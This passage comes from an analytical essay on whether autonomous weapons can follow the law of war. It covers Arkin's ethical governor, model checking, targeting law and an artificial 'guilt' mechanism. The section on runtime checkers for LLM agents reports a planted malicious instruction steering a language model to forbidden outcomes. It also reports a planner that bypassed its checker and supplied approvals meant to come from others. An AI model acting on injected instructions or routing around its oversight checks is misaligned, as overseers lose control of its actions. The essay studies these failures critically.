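The simulations show that the governor's logic can run and that it gave the intended answers in cases its designers had chosen, but not that a robot could supply the facts the logic needs. The aircraft could treat the men as enemy soldiers and the building as a hospital because, as Dennis and Fisher point out, the scenarios provided such information in advance.

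Arkin and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that accurate target identification, a major assumption of their research, was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected machines to surpass people at it eventually because of faster processing, a wider range of sensors and data shared from many viewpoints. But the governor doesn't correct errors in identification. If the perception system confidently labels a farmer as a combatant, the governor will apply the rules for combatants to him.

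The two published cases also give no error rate. A useful trial would run the governor through many situations its designers had not seen, with missing maps and wrong labels, and count both the unlawful attacks it allowed and the lawful ones it blocked.

Nallur points out that the designer of a rule-based governor must decide beforehand which rules to include, so the machine may have no suitable rule when a new situation arises. He sees an advantage in constraints that state what must never happen, because software that enforces one correctly will never enter the forbidden state. But a weapon can reliably obey a rule against firing on wounded soldiers only if its software can tell when it is about to fire on one.

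### Governors outside war

Arkin and Jaeeun Shim later rebuilt the governor for health care. Parkinson's disease can stop patients from controlling their facial muscles, so caregivers miss expressions that normally show how a patient feels, and the relationship may suffer. According to Dennis and Fisher, the health-care governor detects cues such as raised voices, turns them into logical statements, and uses rules to choose the robot's response, such as a spoken comment or a gesture.

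The weapon's governor responds to a proposed action and may block it. The health-care version monitors two people and intervenes only when something seems to be going wrong between them. It usually has more time to act than a robot trying to prevent an accident, and its mistakes, such as an inappropriate comment, do much less harm than a misplaced bomb. The rebuild suggests that the basic design of applying rules to evidence can move between fields, but it shows little about how well the design would work in combat.

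Alan Winfield and colleagues in Bristol instead used a consequence engine, which simulates each action a robot could take and predicts who would be harmed. They tested it on small wheeled robots near a hole in the floor, with other robots standing in for people. If a "human" was heading for the hole, the robot could move into its path to make it turn away. The robot succeeded every time when one human was in danger, but with two it saved at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent.

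Arkin's governor would have been little help at the hole, because it can stop a robot from doing harm but has no rule that makes the robot rescue anyone. The consequence engine can interrupt a robot's task to protect people, but it depends on its simulator to predict correctly what everyone nearby will do. This is hard with two slow robots and harder on a battlefield, where some people are trying to be unpredictable.

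### Proving that software obeys its rules

Unlike testing, which runs a program in a selection of situations, model checking explores every situation that the program, or a simplified model of it, can reach and looks for one in which a stated property fails. If there is none, the property holds throughout the model. Some tools check the program itself. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), a checker called AJPF examines the same code that a robot will run, but does so before the robot operates, so the checking does not slow the robot down.

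Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used the checker AJPF on a rewritten version of the consequence engine. The engine treats harm to humans as worse than harm to the robot, and falling in the hole as worse than a collision. They gave it four abstract actions and let each lead to any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. AJPF covered all 65,536 possible cases.

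Proofs showed that whenever the engine chose an action it predicted would leave a human in the hole, it had predicted the same result for every other action. Similar proofs covered the other outcomes. The engine therefore applied the intended priorities in every case, which no amount of ordinary testing could have guaranteed for a larger system.

However, this did not keep the humans safe. The researchers also placed the robot and two humans on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle, where each human had a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole at each step. One human never fell in, but the other did with a probability of about 72 percent. The robot usually moved first to a far corner, because that was the nearest safe square to its goal, which left the hole between it and the human. The engine applied its priorities correctly throughout, but by the time it had to choose, the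 robot could no longer reach the person in danger.

Dennis and colleagues note that their engine looks only one action ahead, so it cannot avoid a move that will later leave it with only bad options. It also treats an outcome as equally bad in every context, and someone outside the system must set the priorities.

A related project applied model checking to an unmanned aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. The designers wrote an ethical policy, a finite set of principles ranked by how serious it is to violate each one. The aircraft's planner proposes several landing plans and labels each with the principles it would violate. A decision program then chooses the plan with the fewest and least serious violations. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) reports that the checker went through every combination of available plans and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft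 would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) proves that the program chooses the most ethical available plan, but only "to the best of its beliefs". If the program believes that a field is empty while children are playing in it, it can land there without violating the proven property. It also cannot choose a better landing that the planner did not propose.

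A similar proof for Arkin's governor could show that it never lets a command to fire through while the blackboard contains a statement that the attack would damage a hospital. This would rule out a whole class of programming errors. Such errors arise easily. Nallur describes a robot that relied on numerical scores, where a small typing mistake could have reversed its ethical priorities. But the proof would not show that the hospital appears on the blackboard, that the blast radius is right, or that the rule expresses what the law requires.

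Dennis and Fisher make the last point more generally, warning that designers can make mistakes both in writing rules that reflect people's values and in programming those rules. They propose splitting a governor into several specialised programs, which would each judge one kind of fact, such as a risk to safety, and a central arbiter, which would apply the rules to their findings. Engineers could then prove properties of the arbiter and test the accuracy of the other programs separately. In a weapon, this would make it clearer whether a wrongful strike came from a bad rule or a bad observation.

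Nallur objects that the aircraft proof assumes a single, foreseen context and only one possible plan. The objection about plans seems mistaken, since the checker examined many combinations of them, but the objection about context is fair. The proof covers only the kinds of plans and principles that the designers put into the model, and a war is likely to produce others.

There is also a theoretical limit. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, use this result to construct a case in which a robot has two options and one is clearly better, but no algorithm can determine which. They admit the case is artificial. The case rules out a machine that always makes the right moral choice,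 but it matters less for a governor that has a limited set of rules and may hold fire when in doubt, and bad data are a much more likely cause of a wrongful strike.

### Targeting law since Arkin

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, researchers in the Netherlands, have returned to coding the law of war. Their paper *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* proposes a targeting system designed from the start to comply with the law, combining parts that learn from data with parts that apply explicit knowledge. In principle this addresses a weakness of a governor added to other software, which can assess only the attacks and evidence that software gives it. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) presents a formal model of such a system and an experiment to test it.

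The targeting system remains hypothetical. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, set out the legal tests it would have to apply and the variables it would need. They leave the military to decide whether to delegate any of these tasks to the device. In their view, a commander who delegates them remains responsible for knowing how reliable the device is, roughly predicting how it will behave, and making sure it can withstand likely enemy countermeasures. A commander who cannot do these things would have little reason to rely on the coded law.

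### Rule-checkers around learned systems

Model checking suits programs whose beliefs and rules people can read. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends using such programs for a system's main decisions so that engineers can verify them. Large language models do not store their rules in a readable form. Researchers have therefore returned to an arrangement like Arkin's, in which a separate checker examines the model's proposals before they take effect.

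*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this method from training a model to behave safely. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes several recent checkers. AgentSpec lets developers write rules that take effect when triggered as the model runs, and Progent restricts which software tools the model may use. GuardAgent uses a second AI agent to write and run code that checks the first agent's actions against a policy. ShieldAgent turns policy documents into rules with probabilities attached. These checkers are general tools for software agents, and most of their tests concern attacks on the agent's safety, so they are not evidence about weapons.

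Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, use rules that are closer to military law. Their checker monitors a simulated planner for evacuating wounded soldiers, which must follow rules about protected medical flights, patient records and deadlines. The planner has no weapon and does not fly the aircraft.

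Some of these rules are hard to enforce one action at a time. An aircraft may lawfully carry a protective medical marking, cross the front line, or carry ammunition, but doing all three at once misuses the marking. The checker therefore keeps a record of earlier actions and combines tests of where things are, when events happened, and what the documents contain. It tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulated world and allows it in the original only if the result complies.

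In 400 simulated missions with a simple planner that did not include the rules about releasing records, 77 percent ended in a violation without the checker and none did with it. The checker reduced the share of missions that delivered the patient's record from 100 to 85 percent, because the planner abandoned 60 missions when it could not reach any facility that complied with the rules. A rule-checker ought to behave this way, but an army would notice that a machine that obeys the law will sometimes fail at its task.

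The researchers also tested the checker with a small language model, and in some runs they planted a malicious instruction among the model's inputs. With the instruction present, the model reached a forbidden outcome in 6 of 12 runs without the checker and in none of 12 with it. Twelve runs are too few to say much about larger models. In runs without a planted instruction, the checker still blocked an average of 4.6 actions per run, so it interfered quite often with ordinary work.

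These results hold only for actions that pass through the checker. Kekatos and colleagues discovered that some actions bypassed it, and that the planner could supply approvals that should have come from someone else. They fixed the faults they found, but could not claim to have found them all. A weapon would have the same problem if any part of its software could fire it without going through the governor.

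When several machines work together, each may obey its own rules while the group breaks a rule that applies to all of them. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated surveillance swarm in which checks on individual machines missed such a breach, but a check on the whole mission caught it. The design also deals with missing information, the problem that an unseen hospital poses for Arkin's governor. If reports from part of the swarm go missing, the checker records the answer as unknown instead of assuming that nothing is wrong. A weapon's governor could do the same and hold fire when it lacks the information to apply a prohibition, though an enemy might then stop it from firing by jamming its communications.

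Adding a checker does not guarantee an improvement. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* reports that the checks its experiment ran before actions had no significant effect. Each design needs to be tested separately, in conditions close to those it will face.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes to write rules of engagement, targeting directives and mission plans as legal clauses that a computer can execute, after a legal officer has reviewed them. For certain kinds of engagement, several designated officers would each have a separate legal check, and the system could use force only if every check allowed it. A single faulty or compromised component therefore could not authorise an attack. The paper leaves the proposal's application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

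## Can a machine judge who may be attacked and how much civilian harm is excessive?

Arkin's governor applies its rules to labels such as "combatant" and to an estimate of civilian harm, both of which must come from other software or people. Distinction means giving people the right labels, and proportionality means judging whether the expected harm is excessive. Machines can already tell a tank from a car or recognise an enemy uniform, but they have much more trouble with people whose legal status depends on what they are doing or intend.

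### Who counts as a target

An attacker may target a civilian only while that civilian takes a direct part in the fighting. ICRC guidance sets three conditions for direct participation, which Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* explains. The civilian's act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to harm protected people or property. It must cause the harm directly, for instance as part of a specific combat operation. It must be meant to help one side at the expense of the other.

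These conditions concern causes and purposes, which a camera cannot record. A man on a hill with a phone may be correcting mortar fire or calling his sister. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article that largely defends autonomous weapons, acknowledges that some acts by which civilians can lose their protection are hard to detect. Its examples are keeping lookout, calling in mortar strikes by phone, carrying supplies to combat units and laying improvised bombs.

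Lawyers also disagree about the test. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, argues that the Red Cross guidance gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity and so counts too few acts as direct participation. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes a civilian who, with hostile intent, sends an autonomous cyber system against a defined military target. The usual test puts this person in the same category as scientists and weapons makers, who contribute only indirectly to the war. Two armies could therefore program the same weapon with different definitions of a target and both claim to follow the law.

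If an attacker is unsure whether someone is a civilian, the law requires the attacker to treat that person as one. A programmer can turn this into a cautious rule that the machine must never fire at a person without a uniform unless that person is using a weapon against someone. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that software can recognise a weapon and see where it points. The software must check more than whether someone is armed, because many civilians carry guns in civil wars and failed states. The rule would also protect a man without a uniform who was directing mortar fire by phone, so an army might not accept it.

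### Surrender and wounds

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* disputes the common criticism that a machine cannot recognise surrender because it cannot read minds. The article argues that the law protects a combatant who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the person surrendering has to make that intention clear. Soldiers can lay down their arms and raise their hands, wave a white flag or call out. Aircraft can waggle their wings, and ships can lower their flags. The article says that machines can reliably recognise patterns like these and that some existing weapons already do.

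The philosopher Robert Sparrow is less confident. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) suggests that a robot might find enemy soldiers by looking for a body-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But a soldier who has just laid his rifle at his feet to surrender would still match that profile. To spare him, the robot must also recognise that he is surrendering. The signals for surrender differ between countries and between types of unit, so Sparrow thinks that recognising surrender ultimately means recognising an intention.

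Enemy troops can exploit a weapon that honours these signals by raising their hands whenever it appears and going back to fighting once it has left. The law forbids this kind of false surrender as a form of perfidy, but a weapon could punish it only by judging whether a surrender was sincere. Sparrow adds that a weapon usually cannot take prisoners. If no friendly troops are nearby to do so, soldiers who surrendered to it might be entitled to rejoin the war after a reasonable time.

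Computer vision has improved greatly since 2015, so Sparrow's doubts about perception carry less weight now. Enemies could still pretend to surrender, but a designer could accept that this will sometimes fool the weapon. A weapon that held fire whenever it recognised a signal of surrender would let some enemies escape, but it would not need to judge anyone's sincerity. It could still kill people who were surrendering if it failed to see their signal.

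Wounds are harder to judge because a wounded person may give no signal. The law protects wounded soldiers only if their wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, so a bleeding soldier who keeps firing may still be attacked. A soldier lying still may be unconscious, hiding or taking aim. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at each man before firing, but a pilot strafing it cannot.

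The article applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, arguing that what a weapon's sensors can show affects how much care the law expects. Taken alone, this would let an army reduce its duties by buying worse sensors, but the duty of precaution works against that. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British non-profit Article 36, points out that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the law does not protect their target. A commander who has a better sensor available would therefore have trouble justifying the use of a worse one.

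### When 99 percent accuracy is not enough

The governor blocks an attack if the certainty of the identification falls below a threshold. In a system that learns from images, that certainty is usually a score between 0 and 1. The score is well calibrated if, for example, the software is right in 99 percent of the cases it scores 0.99. Developers can check this on test images, but learned classifiers often give scores that are too high, and the scores tend to become less reliable in conditions unlike those in training. Smoke, snow or an unfamiliar uniform may be enough to make a wrong identification score above the threshold.

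Even an accurate classifier can make many mistakes when combatants are rare. In a hypothetical crowd of 10,000 people, 100 are combatants, and a classifier correctly labels 99 percent of combatants and 99 percent of civilians. It would identify 99 of the combatants, but it would also label 99 civilians as combatants.

| | Labelled combatant | Labelled civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 99 | 1 | 100 |
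| Civilians | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Half of the people labelled as combatants are civilians. The classifier makes a mistake about only 1 civilian in 100, but there are 99 times as many civilians as combatants. If *a* is the accuracy for both groups and *p* is the proportion of combatants in the crowd, the chance that a person labelled as a combatant really is one is

*ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*))

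With the same accuracy, the chance that a person the weapon selects is a combatant is 99 percent if half the crowd are combatants and about 9 percent if only 1 person in 1,000 is. A commander therefore cannot tell from a manufacturer's accuracy figure alone how many of the people a weapon selects will be civilians. That also depends on what share of the people present are combatants, which the commander may not know in a town where fighters wear ordinary clothes.

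Raising the threshold usually makes the weapon select fewer civilians, but it also causes it to miss more combatants. People have to decide how many errors of one kind to accept to avoid the other. In the invented crowd, a classifier that finds 99 combatants could wrongly select only 1 of the 9,900 civilians if 99 percent of the people it selects are to be combatants.

Checking with a second sensor can help a great deal. If it were as accurate as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, requiring both to agree would leave about 98 combatants and 1 civilian. In practice, the mistakes are often related, because a broom that looks like a rifle in one camera's image will probably look like a rifle in another's.

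### Weighing lives against military advantage

Even if a weapon identifies everyone correctly, the attack must still be proportionate. Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the loop*, describe the law of war as a balance between a state's interest in fighting effectively and its interest in limiting harm. The two interests have no common unit. A planner can estimate how many civilians an attack on a bridge will kill, but must weigh those deaths against a military advantage that might be a day's delay to an enemy column. That advantage also changes with events. Destroying the bridge matters a great deal the night before the column crosses and perhaps very little the day after.

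Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available. A committee proposed this standard when it reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the United Nations war crimes tribunal. It also conceded that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh military advantage and civilian harm differently. In a 2020 experiment, Daniel Statman and colleagues asked military officers and academic experts how many civilian deaths they would accept in particular scenarios, and the answers varied widely.

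This disagreement makes it hard to train a machine or test one. Engineers can check whether software has recognised a tank because people can agree afterwards on whether it was one, but there is no similarly agreed answer on whether civilian harm was excessive. They could train software to predict what most officers would approve, but if those officers had been approving too much harm, the software would copy them.

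A fixed table, such as the one in Arkin's governor, avoids the problem by having people decide in advance how much civilian harm each level of military necessity can justify. Lawyers can inspect the table before the fighting starts, and a commander's anger on the day won't change it. But it also removes the chance to reconsider. A truck that scored 2 for military necessity yesterday may be carrying the enemy's last missile today. The table also treats each strike separately, so ten drones each allowed to cause "low" harm could together kill more civilians than any commander would have accepted for the same result.

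Armies already use numbers when planning strikes. American planners estimate collateral damage from the weapon's effects, the structure of nearby buildings and the number of people likely to be inside at the time of the strike. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on targeting decisions, describes another American figure, the Non-combatant Casualty Value, which is a threshold for acceptable civilian harm.

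A casualty threshold can determine who decides on a strike without determining what they should decide. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that July that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and he had approved them all. Whether the expected harm was excessive still depended on the importance of the target. A strike expected to kill three civilians would be unlawful if the target were trivial, and one expected to kill 31 might be lawful if the target were important enough.

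The estimate of civilian harm is a prediction, and software may well become better than people at making it. At present, a person receives the estimate and can ask how old the information is, wait for the building to empty, or refuse the strike. If an autonomous weapon used the same threshold as its final test, nobody would do any of this at the moment of attack. The estimate might omit a family that had taken shelter in the building that afternoon, and nothing later in the process would correct it.

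### Do the theoretical objections prove it impossible?

Some critics argue that better sensors will not remove these difficulties, because they come from the nature of machines. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, imagines a robot with a perfect ethical reasoner and a single rule against knocking down any tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The robot refuses a direct order to knock down a red tower, but when the operator tells it to stand in front of the tower and go straight ahead, it drives through the cans.

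The programmer can add a rule that driving into a tower destroys it. But the robot might also knock over a neighbouring tower that falls on the red one, and every new ability creates more possibilities of this kind. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of finding the consequences that matter without working through all those that don't. The machine does harm by accident if it considers too few consequences, and is still calculating when the enemy attacks if it considers too many.

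The operator can also lie. If he tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and the tower is green, it accepts the claim. Briggs's improved robot relies on its own sensors, but the operator can still deceive it by saying that the owner has given him the tower. A later version rejects the claims of anyone who has given it a forbidden order, which makes it useless to an honest operator who has mixed up the towers. To tell a liar from someone who made a mistake, the robot needs a theory of mind, the ability to work out what people believe and intend. A weapon would face the same problem if an officer told it that a hospital was empty.

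Briggs shows that perfect rules are not enough, but he writes that nothing in principle prevents a solution, though it may be far off. Large language models have since made the frame problem look less difficult, because they can often name the side effects of an action without a separate rule for each. They may still miss an important one.

Englert and colleagues prove an impossibility result about a hypothetical robot guard. An engineer who may be a saboteur delivers software for a railway switch and hands over all its code. The guard must release her if the software is safe and detain her if some input would make it send a train towards workers on the track.

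The proof starts with Turing's halting problem. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a program would eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program D that reads a program's code, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own code, and does the opposite. When D is given its own code, it stops if H predicts it will run forever and runs forever if H predicts it will stop. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

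The saboteur can build the halting problem into the switch. Her software runs another program for a limited number of steps and redirects the train only if that program stops in time. Longer inputs allow more steps, so some input will endanger the workers if and only if the other program eventually stops. A robot that could always judge the engineer correctly could therefore solve the halting problem.

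The proof does not rule out a robot that is right in nearly all the cases it meets. Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether a human guard could do better. The robot could also detain the engineer unless it had a proof that her code was safe. It would then hold some innocent engineers but never release a saboteur. The paper recommends a similar rule for real weapons, whose makers would have to supply a proof that a computer can check.

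Holding fire could also cause harm. In a military version of the story, drones inspect the software of self-driving convoys and must destroy any convoy whose software terrorists have sabotaged. A drone that holds fire because it cannot decide may leave a convoy to crash. But analysing computer code is a different problem from judging whether a soldier raising his hands is surrendering.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, objects to treating ethics as computation at all. In her chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025), she criticises the philosopher Eric Riesen's argument for autonomous weapons. Under his principle, roughly, anyone who orders another person to achieve a good goal should choose the means that exposes that person to the least risk, as long as it does not violate justice or make the world worse. Schwarz points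 out that the principle does not specify what would violate justice or how to measure whether the world is worse.

Schwarz also draws on Thomas Beschorner and Florian Krause, who argue that human decisions differ from calculations because people imagine possible futures, can decide in unexpected ways, and know that others will judge them. She adds that moral agency depends on relationships between people who are vulnerable to one another, so a machine can at best imitate moral agency.

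If Schwarz is right, a weapon cannot exercise moral judgement however well it performs, but it would not necessarily choose worse targets than a soldier. A machine with no sense of vulnerability could still avoid bombing a block of flats. Her argument bears most on performance in judgements of proportionality. Software that imitates past decisions may do well in familiar cases but badly in a new one, where a commander would have to consider factors missing from the numbers.

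### How good is good enough?

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that people also make mistakes. Trabucco's *Beyond the Ban* compares how well the weapons and human soldiers can comply with the law. The comparison depends on which soldiers are meant. Sparrow distinguishes three standards a machine might have to meet in recognising surrender: doing as well as soldiers actually do, doing as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and coming close to perfection. He thinks people who judge by results should accept a machine that does as well as actual soldiers, since anything better would save lives, but that those who think surrendered soldiers have a right not to be attacked should demand at least reasonable effort.

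*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that even a rather poor classifier can be the lawful choice. In its hypothetical example, an enemy headquarters in a city contains many soldiers and five to ten civilians, and the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The article concludes that the attacker may use the drone, and must use it if the choice is between the drone and the bomb.

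This conclusion is striking because the drone would kill about half of the civilians in the building. It rests on the claim that the attacker is targeting the headquarters and that the civilians' deaths are incidental, as they would be with the bomb. A critic could object that the drone, unlike the bomb, aims at the cleaner herself. The comparison also leaves out other options, such as a remotely piloted drone or an attack after the cleaners have gone home. Still, if the bomb and the drone were the only choices, it would be hard to defend using the bomb to the people it would kill.

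In some settings, there are few civilians to harm or mistake for targets. Sparrow notes that a submarine hunting other submarines is very unlikely to meet a civilian vessel it could mistake for its target, and that air combat often takes place far from civilians. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) adds that weapons built only to hit objects can often rely on very distinctive markers. Some of those objects, such as incoming missiles, have nobody on board, but others have crews who may surrender.

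Weapons aimed at objects can also hit the wrong target on land. An anti-tank weapon might attack a bulldozer, so its user must judge before launch whether anyone is doing construction work nearby. If the weapon searches for hours, that may change while it is searching.

Arkin replies that a machine can wait, since it does not need to protect itself. The most cautious machine would fire only at people who are already firing, which would also avoid most mistakes about surrender. Sparrow points out that enemy troops would soon learn to stop shooting when the weapon came near, as the law allows them to do. The weapon might then keep them from shooting without killing anyone, but it could not do many of the other jobs armies want autonomous weapons to do.

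Waiting helps only if it produces new evidence and the observer uses it properly. On 29 August 2021, American drone operators and analysts, in no danger themselves, followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours. They saw its driver loading water containers and mistook the containers for explosives. The drone strike that followed killed ten civilians, including seven children.

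## Can guilt, compassion or the reading of emotions be built into a weapon?

The ethical governor evaluates each proposed attack separately and keeps no record of the results of earlier ones. If a weapon with a governor had carried out the Kabul strike, it would have assessed its next target by the same rules and given its own estimates the same weight. Guilt can make a soldier more careful after such a mistake. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes software meant to have a similar effect. It adds to a stored number whenever a strike does more harm than expected, and it takes weapons away from the robot as the number grows.

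*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the final report to the Army office that funded the work, describes the governor and related software as an artificial "conscience". Arkin and colleagues are more modest about guilt, writing that the word refers only to a variable that changes the robot's behaviour and that the robot does not feel guilty as a person might.

### How the ethical adaptor works

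1. **Prediction.** Before the robot fires, the governor estimates the harm to noncombatants, friendly troops and civilian buildings.
2. **Assessment.** After the strike, the robot estimates the actual harm from its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence.
3. **Comparison.** For each type of harm *i*, guilt increases if *dᵢ* − *d̂ᵢ* > *tᵢ*, where *dᵢ* is the observed harm, *d̂ᵢ* is the predicted harm and *tᵢ* is a tolerance. Setting the tolerance for noncombatant casualties to zero makes every unexpected one count.
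4. **Amount.** The adaptor computes how much guilt the strike deserves and adds it to a running total.
5. **Restriction.** Each class of weapon has a guilt threshold, and the most destructive classes have the lowest ones. When the total passes a threshold, the adaptor disables that class for the rest of the mission. At a preset maximum it disables everything.

Criticism from operators or other friendly personnel can also raise the total, which never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. A robot that has lost all its weapons can stay in the field for reconnaissance.

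The amount comes from a psychological model that Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck published in 2003. Their model predicts the probability *P* that a given person will feel guilty in a given situation:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a*(β − θ)

Here β is the power of the situation to cause guilt, θ is the person's threshold for feeling it, and *a* is a weight for the situation. Arkin and Ulam needed a quantity rather than a probability, so they dropped the logarithm:

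Guilt = *a*(β − θ), where β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄ + τ

Each of the four terms multiplies a type of harm, β₁ to β₄, by a weight, σ₁ to σ₄. The right-hand column gives the values Arkin and colleagues used in a simulation published in 2012.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Scaling factor, lower for more important missions | 1 (low importance), 0.75 (medium) or 0.5 (high) |
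| θ | The robot's guilt threshold, set before the mission | Not shown |
| τ | An added amount that comes from operator input | Not shown |
| β₁ | Friendly casualties | Weight σ₁ = ∞ |
| β₂ | Noncombatant casualties | Weight σ₂ = 1 |
| β₃ | Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows | Weight σ₃ = 50 |
| β₄ | Damage to civilian buildings beyond the same limit | Weight σ₄ = 25 |

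### Two dead civilians and a damaged building

In the simulation, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two kill zones on a mission of medium importance. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, and its maximum guilt is 100. It bombs an enemy unit in one zone, having predicted no noncombatant deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground troops then find two noncombatants dead, and the robot detects that the blast has badly damaged a civilian building. The adaptor treats the deaths and the damage as underestimates of one level each:

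0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The sum leaves out θ and τ, which is the same as setting both to zero. The result passes the threshold for bombs, so the adaptor disables them. In the other kill zone the robot has to use a missile, and again more noncombatants die than it predicted. The total reaches the maximum, so the adaptor disables the remaining weapons. An operator can override this, but must take responsibility for doing so and accept an outside review.

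If programmed literally, the formula would never disable anything. In standard computer arithmetic, zero times infinity gives the special value "not a number", and testing whether that value exceeds a threshold always returns false. The prototype did withdraw the bombs, so it must have handled this case differently.

Arkin and colleagues invented all the numbers and call the simulation a proof of concept, but the numbers illustrate what a designer would have to settle. The same strike would add 77 points on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance. Building damage one level over the limit counts as much as 25 noncombatant deaths within the limit. If ten unexpected deaths still counted as an underestimate of one level, they would add 45 points, only slightly more than the 39 for two deaths.

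The maximum also allows several wrongful deaths. If the missile had unexpectedly killed two noncombatants and damaged no buildings, the total would have risen by 39 to 96.75, just short of the maximum. Four people would then have died by mistake, and the robot could still have been armed. A commander could set the maximum low enough that one unexpected death would disarm the robot, but a force with few robots might not accept that.

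### Guilt after the fact

In *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, LaGrandeur (2015) objects that artificial guilt takes effect only after a weapon has committed an atrocity. He also doubts that a robot could learn much from the experience, because few battlefield situations are identical, and he asks how many atrocities it would have to commit before it could avoid them all.

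LaGrandeur is right about timing, since guilt cannot save the first victims and the adaptor has no counterpart to the dread of guilt that may stop a person beforehand. His point about learning applies less well, because the adaptor doesn't need to recognise a similar situation. Once it has disabled the bombs, the robot cannot use them anywhere. This is crude, but it would protect people in situations that nobody foresaw. LaGrandeur also complains that guilt in Arkin's earlier design is either true or false, while human guilt has degrees, but the 2012 version does include degrees of guilt.

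But disabling a weapon does not correct the mistake. If the helicopter's map left out an inhabited building, the map is still wrong when the robot switches to missiles. Arkin and colleagues planned a review after each mission that might add new prohibitions to the governor's rules, but they had not built it by 2012. The adaptor also keeps a guilt total for only one robot, so another helicopter using the same faulty map would start at zero unless someone added a way for robots to share their totals.

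A more basic objection is that the guilt variable just counts damage. A programmer could rename it "excess damage" without changing what the robot does. Smits and De Boeck's components of guilt include judging oneself to be responsible, worrying about what one did and wanting to make amends. Arkin and Ulam replaced these with casualties and damaged buildings.

The number also leaves out cases in which a person might feel very guilty. Arkin's group intended guilt to follow only from unintended effects, so a strike that kills 20 civilians adds nothing to the total if the software predicted 20 deaths. A pilot who knew about the civilians beforehand might think about them for the rest of his life. The adaptor also counts only harm that someone reports or a sensor detects. In the simulation, ground troops found the dead. If no troops had been nearby and the bodies had been under rubble, the total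 might have stayed much lower.

Arkin and colleagues accept that the robot feels nothing, and they defend the adaptor by its effects. As errors accumulate, the robot can only become less destructive, and they think a machine that will stop using its weapons after unexpected harm is better than one that won't. This seems a good argument for including such a limit in any autonomous weapon, but the limit would be just as useful if it weren't described in terms of emotion.

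### Why compassion is harder

The adaptor reacts to harm that a robot can at least try to count. Compassion would have to stop the robot before it fired, as it stopped the soldiers in the cases Walzer collected. Arkin and colleagues left compassion out in 2012, partly because psychologists offered few models of it that a programmer could use. They also argued that a robot that strictly obeys the law of war already shows compassion, because the law protects civilians, the wounded and civilian property. But the law allowed soldiers to kill the men who were spared in Walzer's cases, including the one holding up his trousers.

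Adding mercy to the governor's logic would be simple. A programmer could define a condition *M*, meaning that the target deserves mercy, and make the governor block the attack whenever *M* is true. Since the governor checks prohibitions before obligations, *M* would override an order to fire.

It is hard to define when *M* is true. A rule against shooting people who are undressed would have spared the man in his bath but not the officer lighting a cigarette. A longer list of such rules would spare more people but give enemy soldiers more ways to protect themselves by pretending. The programmer could instead train software to recognise helplessness in general, but the weapon might then unpredictably fail to follow orders, and a commander who had ordered it to stop an attack could lose soldiers as a result.

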